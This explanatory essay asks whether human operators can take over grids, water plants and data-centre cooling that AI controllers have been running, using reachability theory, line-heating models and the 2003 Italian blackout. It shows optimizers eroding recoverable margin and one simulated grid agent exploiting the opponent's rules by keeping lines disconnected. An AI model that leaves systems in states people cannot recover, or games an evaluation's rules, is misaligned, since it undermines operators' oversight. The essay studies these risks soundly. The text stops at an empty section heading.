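# Can People Take Over Infrastructure That AI Has Been Optimizing?

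## How infrastructure is controlled, and the argument about AI and takeover

Automatic controls make most of the small adjustments in power grids, water treatment plants and large cooling systems. Operators, the people in the control room responsible for running the system, monitor it and step in when something unusual happens. Over the past decade, some owners have added an AI controller, which is a learned or AI-driven program that sets or changes how the system runs, either directly or through simpler automation.

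If an AI controller crashes, loses its data feed or behaves oddly enough that someone switches it off, control passes to people or to simpler automation in a handover. The takeover is the work of then keeping the system within its limits and bringing it to a condition that whoever or whatever is now in control can sustain. Most worries about takeover are about whether enough people are on shift and still have the skill. Another is that the AI controller may have left a grid or plant in a condition that even a full crew of experts could neither keep it in nor safely move it out of.

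### The layers of control

An air-cooled data centre illustrates the layers of control. *DCoPilot* (2026), a paper on AI control of data centres, describes the usual design, in which air-cooling units blow cold air at the servers, a chiller cools the water that feeds those units, and a cooling tower gets rid of the heat by evaporation. The valves, fans, pumps and thermometers are the field devices, the bottom layer. Above them are local control loops, each of which compares a measurement with its target value, the setpoint, and opens a valve or speeds up a fan until the two agree. A supervisory system gathers the readings from all the loops, shows them on screens, raises alarms and sends new setpoints down. An optimizer, where the owner has installed one, works out which setpoints would save energy or money, and often which machines should run. The operators are at the top and can normally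 override the layers below. Protective devices are separate from these layers and disconnect a line or stop a machine that has crossed a physical limit, regardless of commands from the other layers.

AI controllers mostly fill the optimizer's role. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments that Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. A rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations normally controls when each chiller runs and which setpoints the local loops receive. The experimenters gave those decisions to a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions work well. Each action specified twelve values, a mix of setpoints and on-off switches. The local loops were unchanged, and control returned to the Sequence of Operations whenever the agent had no safe action left.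 Simple, well-understood automation that takes over in this way is called a fallback controller.

Grids have the same layers, but generation must also match consumption at every moment. Swissgrid, Switzerland's transmission grid operator, corrects mismatches with control energy, which is extra or reduced output that power producers offer. Some of this reserve responds automatically. A slower kind, which operators used to call up by hand, takes 12.5 minutes to activate (Swissgrid, 2022). Operators in the control room decided how much to call up and from which market, assisted at first by a program that only gave advice. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* now forecasts the imbalance and activates the reserve itself, at the lowest cost it can find. It changes how much power flows in and from whom but, according to Swissgrid, not how lines and substations connect.

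### Limits, margin and N-1 security

A power line heats up as the current through it rises, and a hot line sags towards the ground, so each line has a thermal limit. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints that grid operators must always respect: keeping lines within their thermal limits, keeping voltage safe, and balancing generation with consumption. Line loading is the current on a line divided by its thermal limit, so a line with a loading of 1.0 is at its limit. Margin is the distance between the present state and the nearest limit of any kind. In a cooling system, it might be the few degrees between the air temperature at the servers and the temperature at which they shut down.

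Nobody can steer electricity down a chosen line. If a line drops out, its power immediately spreads over the remaining lines, and one of those may overload and disconnect too, which is how blackouts grow. The sudden loss of a component is called a contingency. Grid operators normally aim for N-1 security, meaning the grid can lose any single component and still stay within its limits.

A standard approximation, which Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, use for their own grid controller, gives the new flow on line A after the loss of line B:

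new flow on A = old flow on A + L × flow that B carried

L is the share of B's power that shifts to A when B fails. If A and B are identical parallel lines with no other route between their ends, L is 1. With both at a loading of 0.45, losing one leaves the other at 0.9, which is acceptable. With both at 0.6, the screens still show 40% to spare on each line, but losing one would load the other to 1.2, above its limit. A controller can therefore preserve the current margin while using up the margin that would remain after a failure.

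The value of L also depends on the configuration, meaning which equipment is in service and how it is connected. Opening a line or splitting a substation in two changes L for the lines around it. An operator's memory of which outages are dangerous applies to particular configurations.

Operators also need time to decide. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked with grid, rail and air traffic operators. Their paper, *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describes a "last time to decide" for every action, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. If an overloaded line will disconnect in fifteen minutes and the remedy takes ten minutes to work, the operators have five minutes to find, check and order it.

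### A simulated grid for testing AI controllers

Much of the evidence about AI control of grids comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a competition series that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, in which agents ran a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. At each step an agent saw the state of the whole grid and could switch a line, reconnect equipment inside a substation or adjust generators. Lines that stayed overloaded too long disconnected automatically. Maintenance took other lines out of service, and in one track a programmed opponent cut heavily loaded lines at random times. The game ended when any consumer lost supply. An immediate blackout scored -100, doing nothing scored 0, and finishing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more for cheaper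 operation. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that the basic rules do not require N-1 security. The opponent was meant to push agents towards it.

Agents have become good at this game. On a small grid of 14 substations, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained a program that searches ahead through possible moves, much as chess programs do. It survived an average of 98.43% of a four-week run, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. On the larger 118-bus grid (a bus is a connection point), the controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in the 2026 challenge completed 189 of 208 final scenarios without any learned decision rule. One of its policies keeps selected lines disconnected on purpose, because the game's opponent starts no new attack in a region where one of its target lines is already out. On a real grid, a storm could still hit that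 region, and keeping the lines disconnected would waste capacity.

L2RPN tests whether a grid survives under an AI controller, not whether people could take it over. The 2021 edition came closest to testing a takeover, because agents earned points for raising an alarm in the right part of the grid early enough before a failure. However, nobody had to run the grid after the alarm.

### The argument and the opposing view

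The argument that AI operation can make takeover impossible has four steps.

1. Operation by an AI controller reduces margin, because unused margin costs money or energy and the controller's job is to save both.
2. It produces setpoints and configurations that no operator chose or understands.
3. Control can return to people abruptly, when the AI controller fails or someone switches it off.
4. People therefore inherit states that they cannot take over, however well staffed they are.

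The last clause distinguishes this argument from the familiar complaint that automation erodes skill. More staff and better training would solve that problem, but if this argument is right, they would not be enough.

In the first three steps, thin margin shortens the time before something trips, an unfamiliar configuration lengthens the time operators need to understand the situation and choose an action, and an abrupt handover removes the time they could have spent studying it beforehand. Step 4 follows when operators need more time than they have, or when no safe route out exists. Neither thin margin nor an unfamiliar configuration is enough alone, because a practised crew can often hold a familiar plant close to its limit, and plenty of margin gives operators time to study a configuration they don't know. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that no protective device or fallback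 controller brings the system to safety before people have to act.

Engineers who expect AI operation to be manageable can answer every step of this argument. Designers can write margin into the controller as a constraint. If the grid must be N-1 secure, they can require the AI controller to keep it that way. Software can also test far more outages, far more often, than human operators, who still explore solutions by hand and verify them in simulation, according to Mussi and colleagues. AI operation can also add margin. Rerouting power relieves a congested line using existing equipment, and the scoring formula in Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller rewards spare capacity on every line. That controller's ten-minute look-ahead leaves out unplanned outages, so this is mostly margin of the first kind, margin now. Designers can restrict the controller to configurations that operators have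 studied. They can also make the handover gradual, or route it through a fallback controller, as in the chiller experiments.

The general rule is that the AI controller must stay within the human-recoverable envelope, the set of states from which operators, with their real delays, tools and information, could take over, keep the system safe and return it to a known condition. This would give up some of the savings. But people running a stressed grid by hand also get into states they cannot recover from, and blackouts happened long before AI, so the fair comparison is between AI control and human operation as it actually is.

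The two sides could agree on all the physics. They disagree about whether anyone can work out a real system's envelope in real time, and whether owners would stay within it when that is expensive.

### From "Ironies of Automation" to human fallback

Both views go back to a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes from it the definition of an irony as a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to reduce. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, including the duty to take over when something has gone wrong. To do that, an operator needs a working picture of the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel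 for the process. An operator who has to act immediately does so on minimal information.

Most of this concerns the operator's mind, but Bainbridge also wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by continually correcting for the fault, so no trend shows until the process is beyond control. An operator who takes over then lacks knowledge and also has little room left to correct the plant. The modern argument extends this concern from hidden faults to ordinary optimized operation.

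Bainbridge also argued that if stopping a process is simple and cheap, it should stop automatically, so nobody needs to take it over. The hard cases are processes that someone must stabilize and keep going. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, and a national grid is another. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The paper also contains the beginnings of the opposing view. Bainbridge wrote that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace that they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

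Recent writing on human fallback in AI safety turns the old concern into a practical test, such as whether an organisation could run for 72 hours without its AI, under stress, this week. The proposed remedies are mostly drills, clear triggers for switching the AI off, and named people with authority to do it. These are sensible, but a drill that starts in calm conditions, with the plant in a textbook configuration, would reveal nothing about the states in step 4.

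### How far AI controls infrastructure in 2026

Data centres were the first to move to AI control. In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for people to apply. In August 2018 Gasparik, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that the AI now controlled the cooling directly. According to the trade publication Cooling Post, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picked the best combination that met its safety constraints. The data centre's local control system verified the actions before carrying them out. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that similar methods were later used to tune cooling setpoints in the largest data centres.

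The broadest example in drinking water is K-water, South Korea's state water company, which has installed AI operation at 43 treatment plants, according to a presentation by its own staff (Shin, 2025, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*). The AI covers all eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone. Every one to five minutes, it recalculates and sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules. In its notes on K-water's Hwaseong plant, which has 25 employees and can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the dosing rates as minimal. Before the AI was installed, operators set the dose from laboratory tests and a reference table, and needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. If the AI stopped working during a surge of muddy water, they would presumably return to that slower method. In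 April 2026, Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announced another plant with autonomous operation, this one for the city's own waterworks.

Direct control is rarer and narrower on transmission grids. Swissgrid's autopilot went into operation between January and May 2025. According to Swissgrid (2026), the tool "decides for itself which control energy is currently required", and operators regularly check the results. The company plans to automate more steps of this process.

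Other grid organisations describe AI that advises operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for operators. In March 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for utilities, demonstrated a program that answers plain-English questions about alarms and had just gained "basic suggested actions", according to the slides of its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). GridCompanion, a German assistant presented in April 2026, supports control room staff without intervening in the grid, according to the German electrical engineering association VDE (2026). A product in Eurelectric's *Enline* (June 2026) runs the control room's analysis software and briefs the operators on the findings. Researchers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, have let an AI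 voltage controller drive real inverters and batteries, but the grid was simulated.

L2RPN agents rearrange a transmission grid in simulation, but none of these deployments lets an AI controller do that on a live grid. The use case that Mussi and colleagues drew up with RTE and the grid operator TenneT is also for an assistant that only recommends actions. So the deployed AI controllers mostly change setpoints, doses and purchases, and the evidence on reconfigured grids comes mostly from simulation.

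Even when software only gives advice, it can introduce configurations that operators would not have devised. *GridOptions Tool* describes decision-support software that proposes ways of reconnecting the grid for the following day, and its proposals significantly improve on the strategies operators already know. A person approves the plan, but then runs a grid arranged by an optimizer. The developers treat a strategy's complexity as a drawback to weigh against its physical benefit, which is a small, working example of giving up some performance for a plan people can handle.

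## What makes a state one that people cannot take over

Suppose a power line carries 500 MVA (megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical load) and can carry 800 MVA indefinitely. Control-room software predicts that if a certain component elsewhere failed, the flow on this line would jump to 925 MVA, which it can carry for only 15 minutes. Operators may leave the grid in this state only if they could complete their plan for the failure within those 15 minutes, according to *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification*, a white paper from NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids. Otherwise, they must reduce the predicted flow now. They must also reduce it now, whatever their plan, if the predicted flow is 975 MVA, because the line's highest emergency rating is 950 MVA.

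The screen shows 500 MVA in each of these situations, but they differ in whether people could rescue the line in the time they would have afterwards. For the most critical limits, whose violation could cause cascading outages, that time is at most 30 minutes, according to ps-wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*.

NERC's examples concern failing equipment. An AI controller can fail too, and so would any plan that relies on it. The argument about takeover requires the same kind of test, with the loss of the AI controller as the failure.

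### The human-recoverable set

The human-recoverable set is the set of states that make up the human-recoverable envelope, whether or not anyone uses it as a limit on the AI controller. An exact definition needs the idea of a policy, a rule that picks the next action from what the operators have seen so far. A state x is in the set if

there is a policy π in P such that, for every disturbance w in W, the system starting from x stays inside K and reaches Z by time T.

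K is the region within limits and Z is the set of known conditions that operators can sustain. W is the list of expected disturbances, typically the loss of any one component plus ordinary swings in demand. If W included every conceivable storm, no state would count as one that people can take over.

The set reflects human limits because P, the list of allowed policies, includes only those that human operators could carry out. Operators react with a delay, so their actions can depend only on what the displays showed some time earlier. They can carry out only a limited number of actions per minute, including the time to check each one. They also have to work from the displays, so if two states look identical there, the policy must prescribe the same action in both, even if the right actions differ.

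The AI controller has its own set, defined with the same limits and disturbances but with the policies that the controller can carry out. It may react within seconds and move dozens of setpoints at once. The argument concerns states inside the AI controller's set but outside the human one. The AI controller's set is probably larger in most systems, but it needn't contain the whole human set, because people can do things that the controller can't, such as phoning the control room of a neighbouring country. States outside both sets are dangerous whoever is in charge, so a failed takeover from one of them isn't evidence for the argument.

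### Viability and reachability

Control theorists have studied sets like these for decades, mostly without the human restrictions. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) gives the two most relevant definitions. The viability kernel is the set of starting states from which some sequence of control actions keeps the system within its limits forever. The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which some sequence of actions reaches the target without crossing a limit.

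Operators can keep a grid within its limits indefinitely if its state is in the viability kernel, and they can return it to a standard configuration without breaching those limits if its state is in that configuration's capture basin. A state can be in the kernel but outside the basin, in which case operators can keep the grid within limits but can't return it to the standard configuration without an overload. If operators can sustain the standard configuration indefinitely, every state in the basin is also in the kernel, because they can bring the grid to that configuration safely and keep it there.

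*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a way to compute a viability kernel. The method starts with a list of every state that has at least one action that avoids immediate failure. It removes the actions that lead to a state off the list, then the states with no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes. This removes states where failure is avoidable at the next step but eventually inevitable. A human version would start by also removing every action that people could not take in time. More states would then drop out, and each may have been another state's only way to safety, so a modest restriction on actions can shrink the kernel a lot.

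The definition must be stricter when the system faces disturbances. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) defines the discriminating kernel as the states from which, for every possible disturbance, some sequence of inputs keeps the system within limits. This allows a different sequence for each disturbance, chosen as if the whole disturbance were known in advance. Operators don't know that in advance and need one policy that works whichever disturbance occurs, so the kernel includes too many states even if they act without delay.

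The French grid operator RTE has a practical calculation of the same type. *Congestion management within a multi-service scheduling coordination scheme for large battery storage* (Straub, Maeght and colleagues, 2018) describes a 12 MW, 24 MWh battery planned for an area of western France where wind farms can overload the lines. RTE works backwards from the forecast. If a line would be 1 MW over its limit for an hour, the battery must charge at 1.67 MW, because each megawatt of charging takes only 0.6 MW off that line. It must therefore start the hour with at least 1.67 MWh of free space, plus a little for the roughly five minutes it takes to cut wind output after an outage. Repeating this for each earlier hour gives an upper and a lower bound on the battery's charge throughout the day. As long as the charge starts within the bounds and the forecast holds, a safe schedule exists. Somebody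 who took over when the battery was charged above the upper bound might see no alarm and still be heading for an overload that the battery could not prevent.

Large systems are harder to compute. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that the usual numerical methods, which divide the range of possible states into a finite grid, may label unsafe states as safe. *Power System CBFs* (2026) uses a test that can err only on the side of caution. It calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach. If that region contains no unsafe states, the system is safe; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. A test for takeover should also err on the side of caution, though this rules out some usable states.

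There is less work on people. The closest formal precedent is Matni and Oishi's *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, which classifies human input as assisting the automation, neutral or fighting it, and marks out regions with three levels of safety accordingly. The automation keeps running in that setting, whereas *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) involves a handover. Its method uses reachability to work out when an automated car merging onto a highway could collide with another vehicle, and calls in a human supervisor only then. This calculation shows when a person is needed but not whether they will succeed, and the paper acknowledges that safety still depends on a fallible human.

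### A line that heats up

A stylized power line shows how the human-recoverable set can end well before any physical limit. At a steady current, the line settles at a temperature of 40°C plus 60°C times its loading squared. The square is there because the heat from electrical resistance grows with the square of the current. The limit is 100°C, which the line reaches at a loading of 1.0. It takes time to heat up, with a thermal time constant τ of 15 minutes, meaning that it covers about 63% of the way to its new temperature in that time. Then an outage elsewhere adds 0.30 to its loading. The time until the line reaches its limit is

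t = τ ln((Tf − T0)/(Tf − Tmax))

where T0 is the temperature before the outage, Tf is the temperature at which the line would finally settle, and Tmax is the limit.

| Loading before outage | Loading after | T0 (°C) | Tf (°C) | Minutes to limit, τ = 15 | τ = 5 | τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 69.4 | 100.0 | never exceeds it | never exceeds it | never exceeds it |
| 0.80 | 1.10 | 78.4 | 112.6 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
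| 0.90 | 1.20 | 88.6 | 126.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.25 | 94.2 | 133.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Raising the loading from 0.80 to 0.90 removes almost two thirds of the available time, because the line starts hotter and also heads for a higher final temperature. If operators need ten minutes to notice the problem, choose a remedy and make it work, and the time constant is 15 minutes, they can save a line that started at a loading of up to about 0.84. An automatic controller that needs one minute can save a line that started at up to about 0.98. Loadings between these two values are within the limit and safe while the controller works, but people cannot take over in time if this outage happens.

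Yao, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Simulation of Temperature Evolution of Overhead Transmission Lines*, derive a formula of the same form and present the result as the time left for operators to act. *Forecasting Dynamic Thermal Line Ratings*, from CIGRE, the international association of power grid engineers, gives time constants of 5 to 20 minutes for bare conductors. *Studying Cascading Overload Failures under High Penetration of Wind Generation* (2017) assumes 450 seconds (7.5 minutes) for one typical conductor, which would halve every time in the τ = 15 column. So 15 minutes is realistic but towards the long end of the range, which gives operators more time.

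The model leaves out the weather. Wind matters most, and light winds are erratic. For a line with a limit of 75°C, CIGRE calculates that a rise in wind speed from 0.61 to 3 metres per second lets it carry 60% more current. Yao and colleagues' full heat balance includes sunlight, radiated heat and the rise in resistance as the metal warms. They also divide each line into short segments, since the weather differs along the route and the hottest stretch can fail first. Even with steady weather, their simple formula was up to 73 seconds early in one test against a detailed simulation. That error hardly matters to operators who have 15 minutes, but it is half of the 2.4 minutes in the last row.

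Trees and protective devices can make the real deadline earlier. *Resilience Analysis and Cascading Failure Modeling of Power Systems under Extreme Temperatures* (2020) lowers a line's rating where a hot, sagging conductor might touch vegetation. Straub and colleagues list an "immediate rating" for each line, above which the line opens at once. In winter, one of their lines can carry 81 MW indefinitely and has an immediate rating of 101 MW. If an outage raised that line's loading from 0.95 to 1.25, the flow would just exceed the immediate rating, and the operators would have no time to act.

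The formula also assumes that the line's temperature had settled at T0 before the outage. Optimizers can exploit how slowly lines heat. *Dynamic Line Ratings in AC Optimal Power Flow* (Rabecq, Lee and Sun, 2025) describes such an optimizer for a simulated Texas grid with 2,000 buses. It plans in five-minute steps and limits the temperature a line reaches in each step, rather than the temperature at which it would eventually settle. A line may therefore carry more than its continuous limit for a while, as long as the plan reduces the current in time. In the stylized model, a line at 95°C with a loading of 1.10 reaches its limit in five minutes even without an outage. If the optimizer stopped halfway through such a plan, the operators would quickly have to reduce the current themselves.

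People taking over would also need to know how much power the line had been carrying. *Unlocking Transmission Flexibility under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes defining a line's rating over a day as a set of allowed sequences of flows, because how much more the line can carry at any moment depends on how much it has already heated up. The same method can also lower a rating in hot, windless weather. Both papers use conventional optimization, but a learned controller with the same objective could find the same spare capacity.

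### Too little time before a limit

The simplest way for a state to fall outside the human-recoverable set is for the deadline for a decision to pass before operators can make one. The blackout in Italy on 28 September 2003, which involved no AI controller, is a borderline case because operators had just enough time. At 03:01, the Lukmanier line, a Swiss line feeding Italy, touched a tree and tripped, and its power moved to other lines. One of them, the San Bernardino line, could carry its new load for about 15 minutes before its conductor passed 80°C, according to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators.

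Italy could have remedied this by shutting down the pumps that were using about 3,500 MW to move water uphill into reservoirs. Its control room could have that done in about five minutes, so the last time to decide was about 03:11. The Swiss coordination centre phoned Rome at 03:11, but it asked Italy to cut imports by only 300 MW, and the cut took effect at 03:21. The San Bernardino line tripped at 03:25. Twelve seconds later Italy had lost its connections to the rest of Europe, and two and a half minutes after that the country had blacked out.

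UCTE's committee concluded that the grid had been N-1 secure before the first line tripped, because shutting down the pumps would have been enough and was on the Swiss operators' checklist. People could also have recovered the grid by the definition used here, but only barely. In a similar state that allowed ten minutes, the operators would have had to make the right call at 03:06, while they were still trying to restore the first line.

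RTE's lines with batteries are a different kind of hard case. Straub and colleagues describe a line that can carry 70 MW indefinitely in summer. If an outage raises its flow above 81 MW, there is time only for fast remedies, such as using the battery or rerouting power. Cutting wind output takes about five minutes, which is too slow unless something faster has already brought the flow below 81 MW. With the battery ready, RTE can accept a flow of, say, 95 MW after an outage, and so operate closer to the ratings. Without it, operators would have to reroute power almost at once. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (2018) describes an even tighter case, in which a controller acts every two seconds. The margin below the limit therefore only has to cover how much the flow can change in two seconds, while a person would need a far larger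 margin.

Yet this is ordinary fast automation, and it could keep running if someone switched off an AI optimizer above it. Whether people can take over such a line depends on which automation is removed and which stays. The definition should count whatever stays as one of the operators' tools. An analysis based on fully manual operation would classify many states as impossible to take over, even though nobody would ever have to run them by hand.

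### Too many steps, or steps in a strict order

Some remedies require many actions, and some work in only one order because every intermediate state must also be within limits. At a loading of 0.80, the stylized line reaches its limit 15 minutes after the outage, which leaves enough time for a remedy of six two-minute switching actions, or 12 minutes in total. At 0.90, it reaches its limit in 5.4 minutes, and operators could complete only two of the six. More operators can help if the actions are independent, but they help little if each action has to wait for the result of the one before.

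The Swiss operators first tried to reconnect the line, which usually works after a line has touched a tree. An automatic device blocked this because the phase angle across the line was above 30°. The phase angle measures how far the voltage at one end is out of step with the voltage at the other. It was that large because the remaining lines were heavily loaded, so power flows had to fall before the line could go back into service. Coordinating the failed attempts and possible Swiss countermeasures took ten of the fifteen minutes.

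This sequence was short, and operators who knew the order could have completed it. It was difficult because the wrong first step looked right and used up the time. An unfamiliar configuration could cause the same mistake in a longer sequence, since a first step that operators learned on one arrangement of lines may not work on another.

A state that takes many steps to recover from can still be one that people can take over, as the recovery from the same blackout shows. Engineers restarted the Italian grid piece by piece. At one stage they could not energize the lines along the Adriatic coast without causing excessive voltages, and an attempt to extend the supply to a substation in the south failed because of phase angles, so they used other routes. The Italian system was fully under control again at 21:40, more than 18 hours after the collapse. The steps had to follow a strict order and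 there were several setbacks, but people could complete them because no line was going to overheat in the next quarter of an hour. A long sequence makes takeover impossible when a deadline is too close or when one of the steps cannot be done safely.

### Too little visibility of what the controller was doing

An AI controller can hold a reading steady by compensating for a problem that the reading then doesn't show. One of the lines in Straub and colleagues' study can carry 77 MW indefinitely in summer. Suppose that its flow is exactly 77 MW while RTE's battery charges at its full 12 MW. The charging takes 7.2 MW off the line, which would otherwise carry 84.2 MW, more than the 82 MW limit at which slower remedies still have time to work. The battery can charge at that rate for at most two hours before it is full. The operator should start cutting wind output now, but one who could see only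 the line's flow could not tell this from a natural flow of 77 MW with the battery idle, when nothing needs doing.

Operators might be able to recover from either state if they knew which one they were in. If they can't tell, they need an action that is safe in both. Here they could cut wind output, though they would lose some energy. A state becomes impossible to take over when the possible states require incompatible actions and operators can't find out in time which one they are in.

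In Switzerland the missing information was more basic. The operators knew about the overload on the San Bernardino line, which their software had correctly predicted, but they did not know that the line could stand it for only about 15 minutes. Their routine analysis of possible outages also did not calculate phase angles, so nothing had warned them that they might be unable to reconnect the Lukmanier line. The Swiss centre added that calculation afterwards. The poor visibility was therefore partly avoidable, because the operators' screens could have shown these numbers.

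That is encouraging for the engineers who think AI operation can be manageable. A display could show what each battery or valve is offsetting and how long it can continue. *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) treats display design as a mathematical problem. People using an automated system, such as a commercial aircraft, see a simplified version of it, and Oishi and colleagues look for simplifications that preserve the information about which states are safe. Such a display is easier to design for one battery than for a learned controller that spreads its compensation over dozens of setpoints, because there may be no short list of numbers from which an operator could understand what the controller is doing.

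### Problems that look similar

A takeover can fail for reasons unrelated to the state of the system. To separate those reasons from the effects of the state, we can imagine the same handover with a full, practised crew and working controls, then with the AI controller still running, and then from a starting state with more margin or a simpler configuration.

| Problem | Would the full crew succeed? | Would the AI controller have coped? | Would a calmer starting state have helped? |
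|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Too few staff | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Missing manual switches | Yes, once someone installs them | Yes | Perhaps |
| Damage that nobody could reverse | No | No | Only before the damage |
| A process that no person could ever run by hand | No | Yes | No |
| A state outside the human-recoverable set | No | Yes | Yes |

The fifth row is easy to confuse with the last row. The electronics that connect a solar farm to the grid adjust their output many times a second, and no person could do this in any state of the grid. Running the grid more calmly would not change that, so the owner needs backup automation. The argument about AI operation applies where people could have run the system from a different state while serving the same customers.

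Skill and staffing are harder to separate from the state because they affect how fast a crew reacts and how many actions it can take. A practised crew with a plan ready might need four minutes where another needs ten, which would move the boundary in the stylized example from a loading of 0.84 to about 0.92. The human-recoverable set therefore has to be defined for a specific crew, and a claim that people cannot take over a state should hold for the best crew the owner could realistically have on shift.

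The Italian blackout doesn't meet that standard. The Swiss centre had one operator on duty, who had to handle both the reconnection and the possible countermeasures. A second person could have been calling Rome. After the blackout, the centre began recruiting to put two operators on each shift, and Swiss and Italian operators began training together. The grid companies also changed the state of the grid by reducing how much power Italy could import, by a lot at off-peak hours and slightly during the day, so that the next operator to lose a line would start further from the limit.

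## Does AI operation run systems closer to their limits?

After the 2003 blackout, the grid companies gave up cheap imports to gain margin. An optimizer tends to do the opposite. It will reduce margin wherever that saves money, unless its designers put a price on margin or set a minimum. How close this brings a system to a physical limit depends on where the designers set the limits in the software and how much more the owner asks of the system once it runs better.

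### Why the cheapest plan is often at a limit

Suppose a city uses 800 MW. A distant plant sells power at €20 per megawatt-hour over a line that can carry 500 MW, and a local plant supplies the rest at €50. If x is the number of megawatts on the line, the hourly cost in euros is

20x + 50(800 − x) = 40,000 − 30x

Every extra megawatt on the line saves €30 an hour, so the cheapest plan sets x to 500, which brings the line's loading to 1.0. A person scheduling the plants by hand might have chosen 450 MW without working out that this cost an extra €1,500 an hour. Real grids have thousands of variables, but if costs and limits are linear, as they are here, a cheapest plan always lies at a corner where several limits meet.

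Being at a limit isn't necessarily dangerous. If two identical 500 MW lines connect the distant plant and the designers require N-1 security, either line must be able to carry the whole flow alone. The cheapest permitted plan then sends 250 MW over each line, which is at the N-1 limit but only half of each line's thermal limit.

Operating limits usually include a buffer for uncertainty, and an optimizer with better information can shrink it. Suppose the actual flow on the single line differs from the forecast by a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 40 MW. Operators who plan for two standard deviations schedule 420 MW, and the flow exceeds 500 MW about 2.3% of the time. If an AI controller's forecasts halve the standard deviation, it can schedule 460 MW at the same risk and save another €1,200 an hour.

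The smaller buffer adds no risk while the forecasts work. But if the AI controller fails and its forecasts are lost, the operators are back to a forecast error of 40 MW with a buffer of only 40 MW, and the chance of exceeding the limit is about 16% until they reduce the flow.

Faster control has a similar effect. K-water's operators responded slowly to sudden changes in the water when they set chemical doses by hand, so a prudent operator would have dosed for somewhat dirtier water than the plant was receiving. A faster controller could do without most of that extra chemical.

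The plan that uses the least energy can also keep equipment far from a limit. A fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed for a quarter of the power. An optimizer that finds this will run more fans, each with ample spare capacity. The same optimizer may let the air at the servers get warmer, because chilling it takes energy. The plant then has more margin in airflow but less in temperature, so a claim that AI has made it run "closer to its limits" needs to specify which limit.

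### The law of stretched systems

Owners also respond to efficiency gains by asking more of the system. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), a paper on hospital safety, cites Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems": "every system always operates at its capacity", and when a system improves, people soon push it to its new maximum.

Their main example is a large American hospital with no free beds. Patient A could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. Patient B was in the recovery room, waiting for an intensive care bed. Patient C was in that bed, well enough to move to a ward, but patient D still occupied the ward bed, ready to go home and waiting for a relative with a car. The hospital ran like this for about five weeks. Its managers coped by matching expected discharges with the times operations were due to end, which used the beds even more fully. With no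 spare beds in any unit, a late relative held up the operating room instead of affecting only one ward.

Cook and Rasmussen explain this with a model in which cost and workload pressures push an organisation's current state, its operating point, towards a boundary where accidents happen. Nobody knows exactly where that boundary is until there is an accident, so organisations keep to an accepted margin inside it. After a long period without accidents, the accepted margin tends to creep outwards. Cook and Rasmussen warn that new information technology may move the accident boundary outwards without making the organisation safer, because the accepted margin may move outwards too.

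If an AI controller can clear an overload in one minute where operators need ten, the grid can safely carry higher loads while the controller is running. An owner who then accepts higher loads may be no more likely to have an accident in normal operation. But operators still need ten minutes, so the grid may now routinely run at loads that would be unsafe under human control.

This "law" is a generalization from experience. Cook and Rasmussen present their model as a description and say that there has been little research on it. They also point out exceptions: commercial aviation and nuclear power, both closely regulated, have kept their margins relatively fixed. So stretching is a strong tendency, but an owner or regulator can resist it.

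### Efficient but vulnerable computing services

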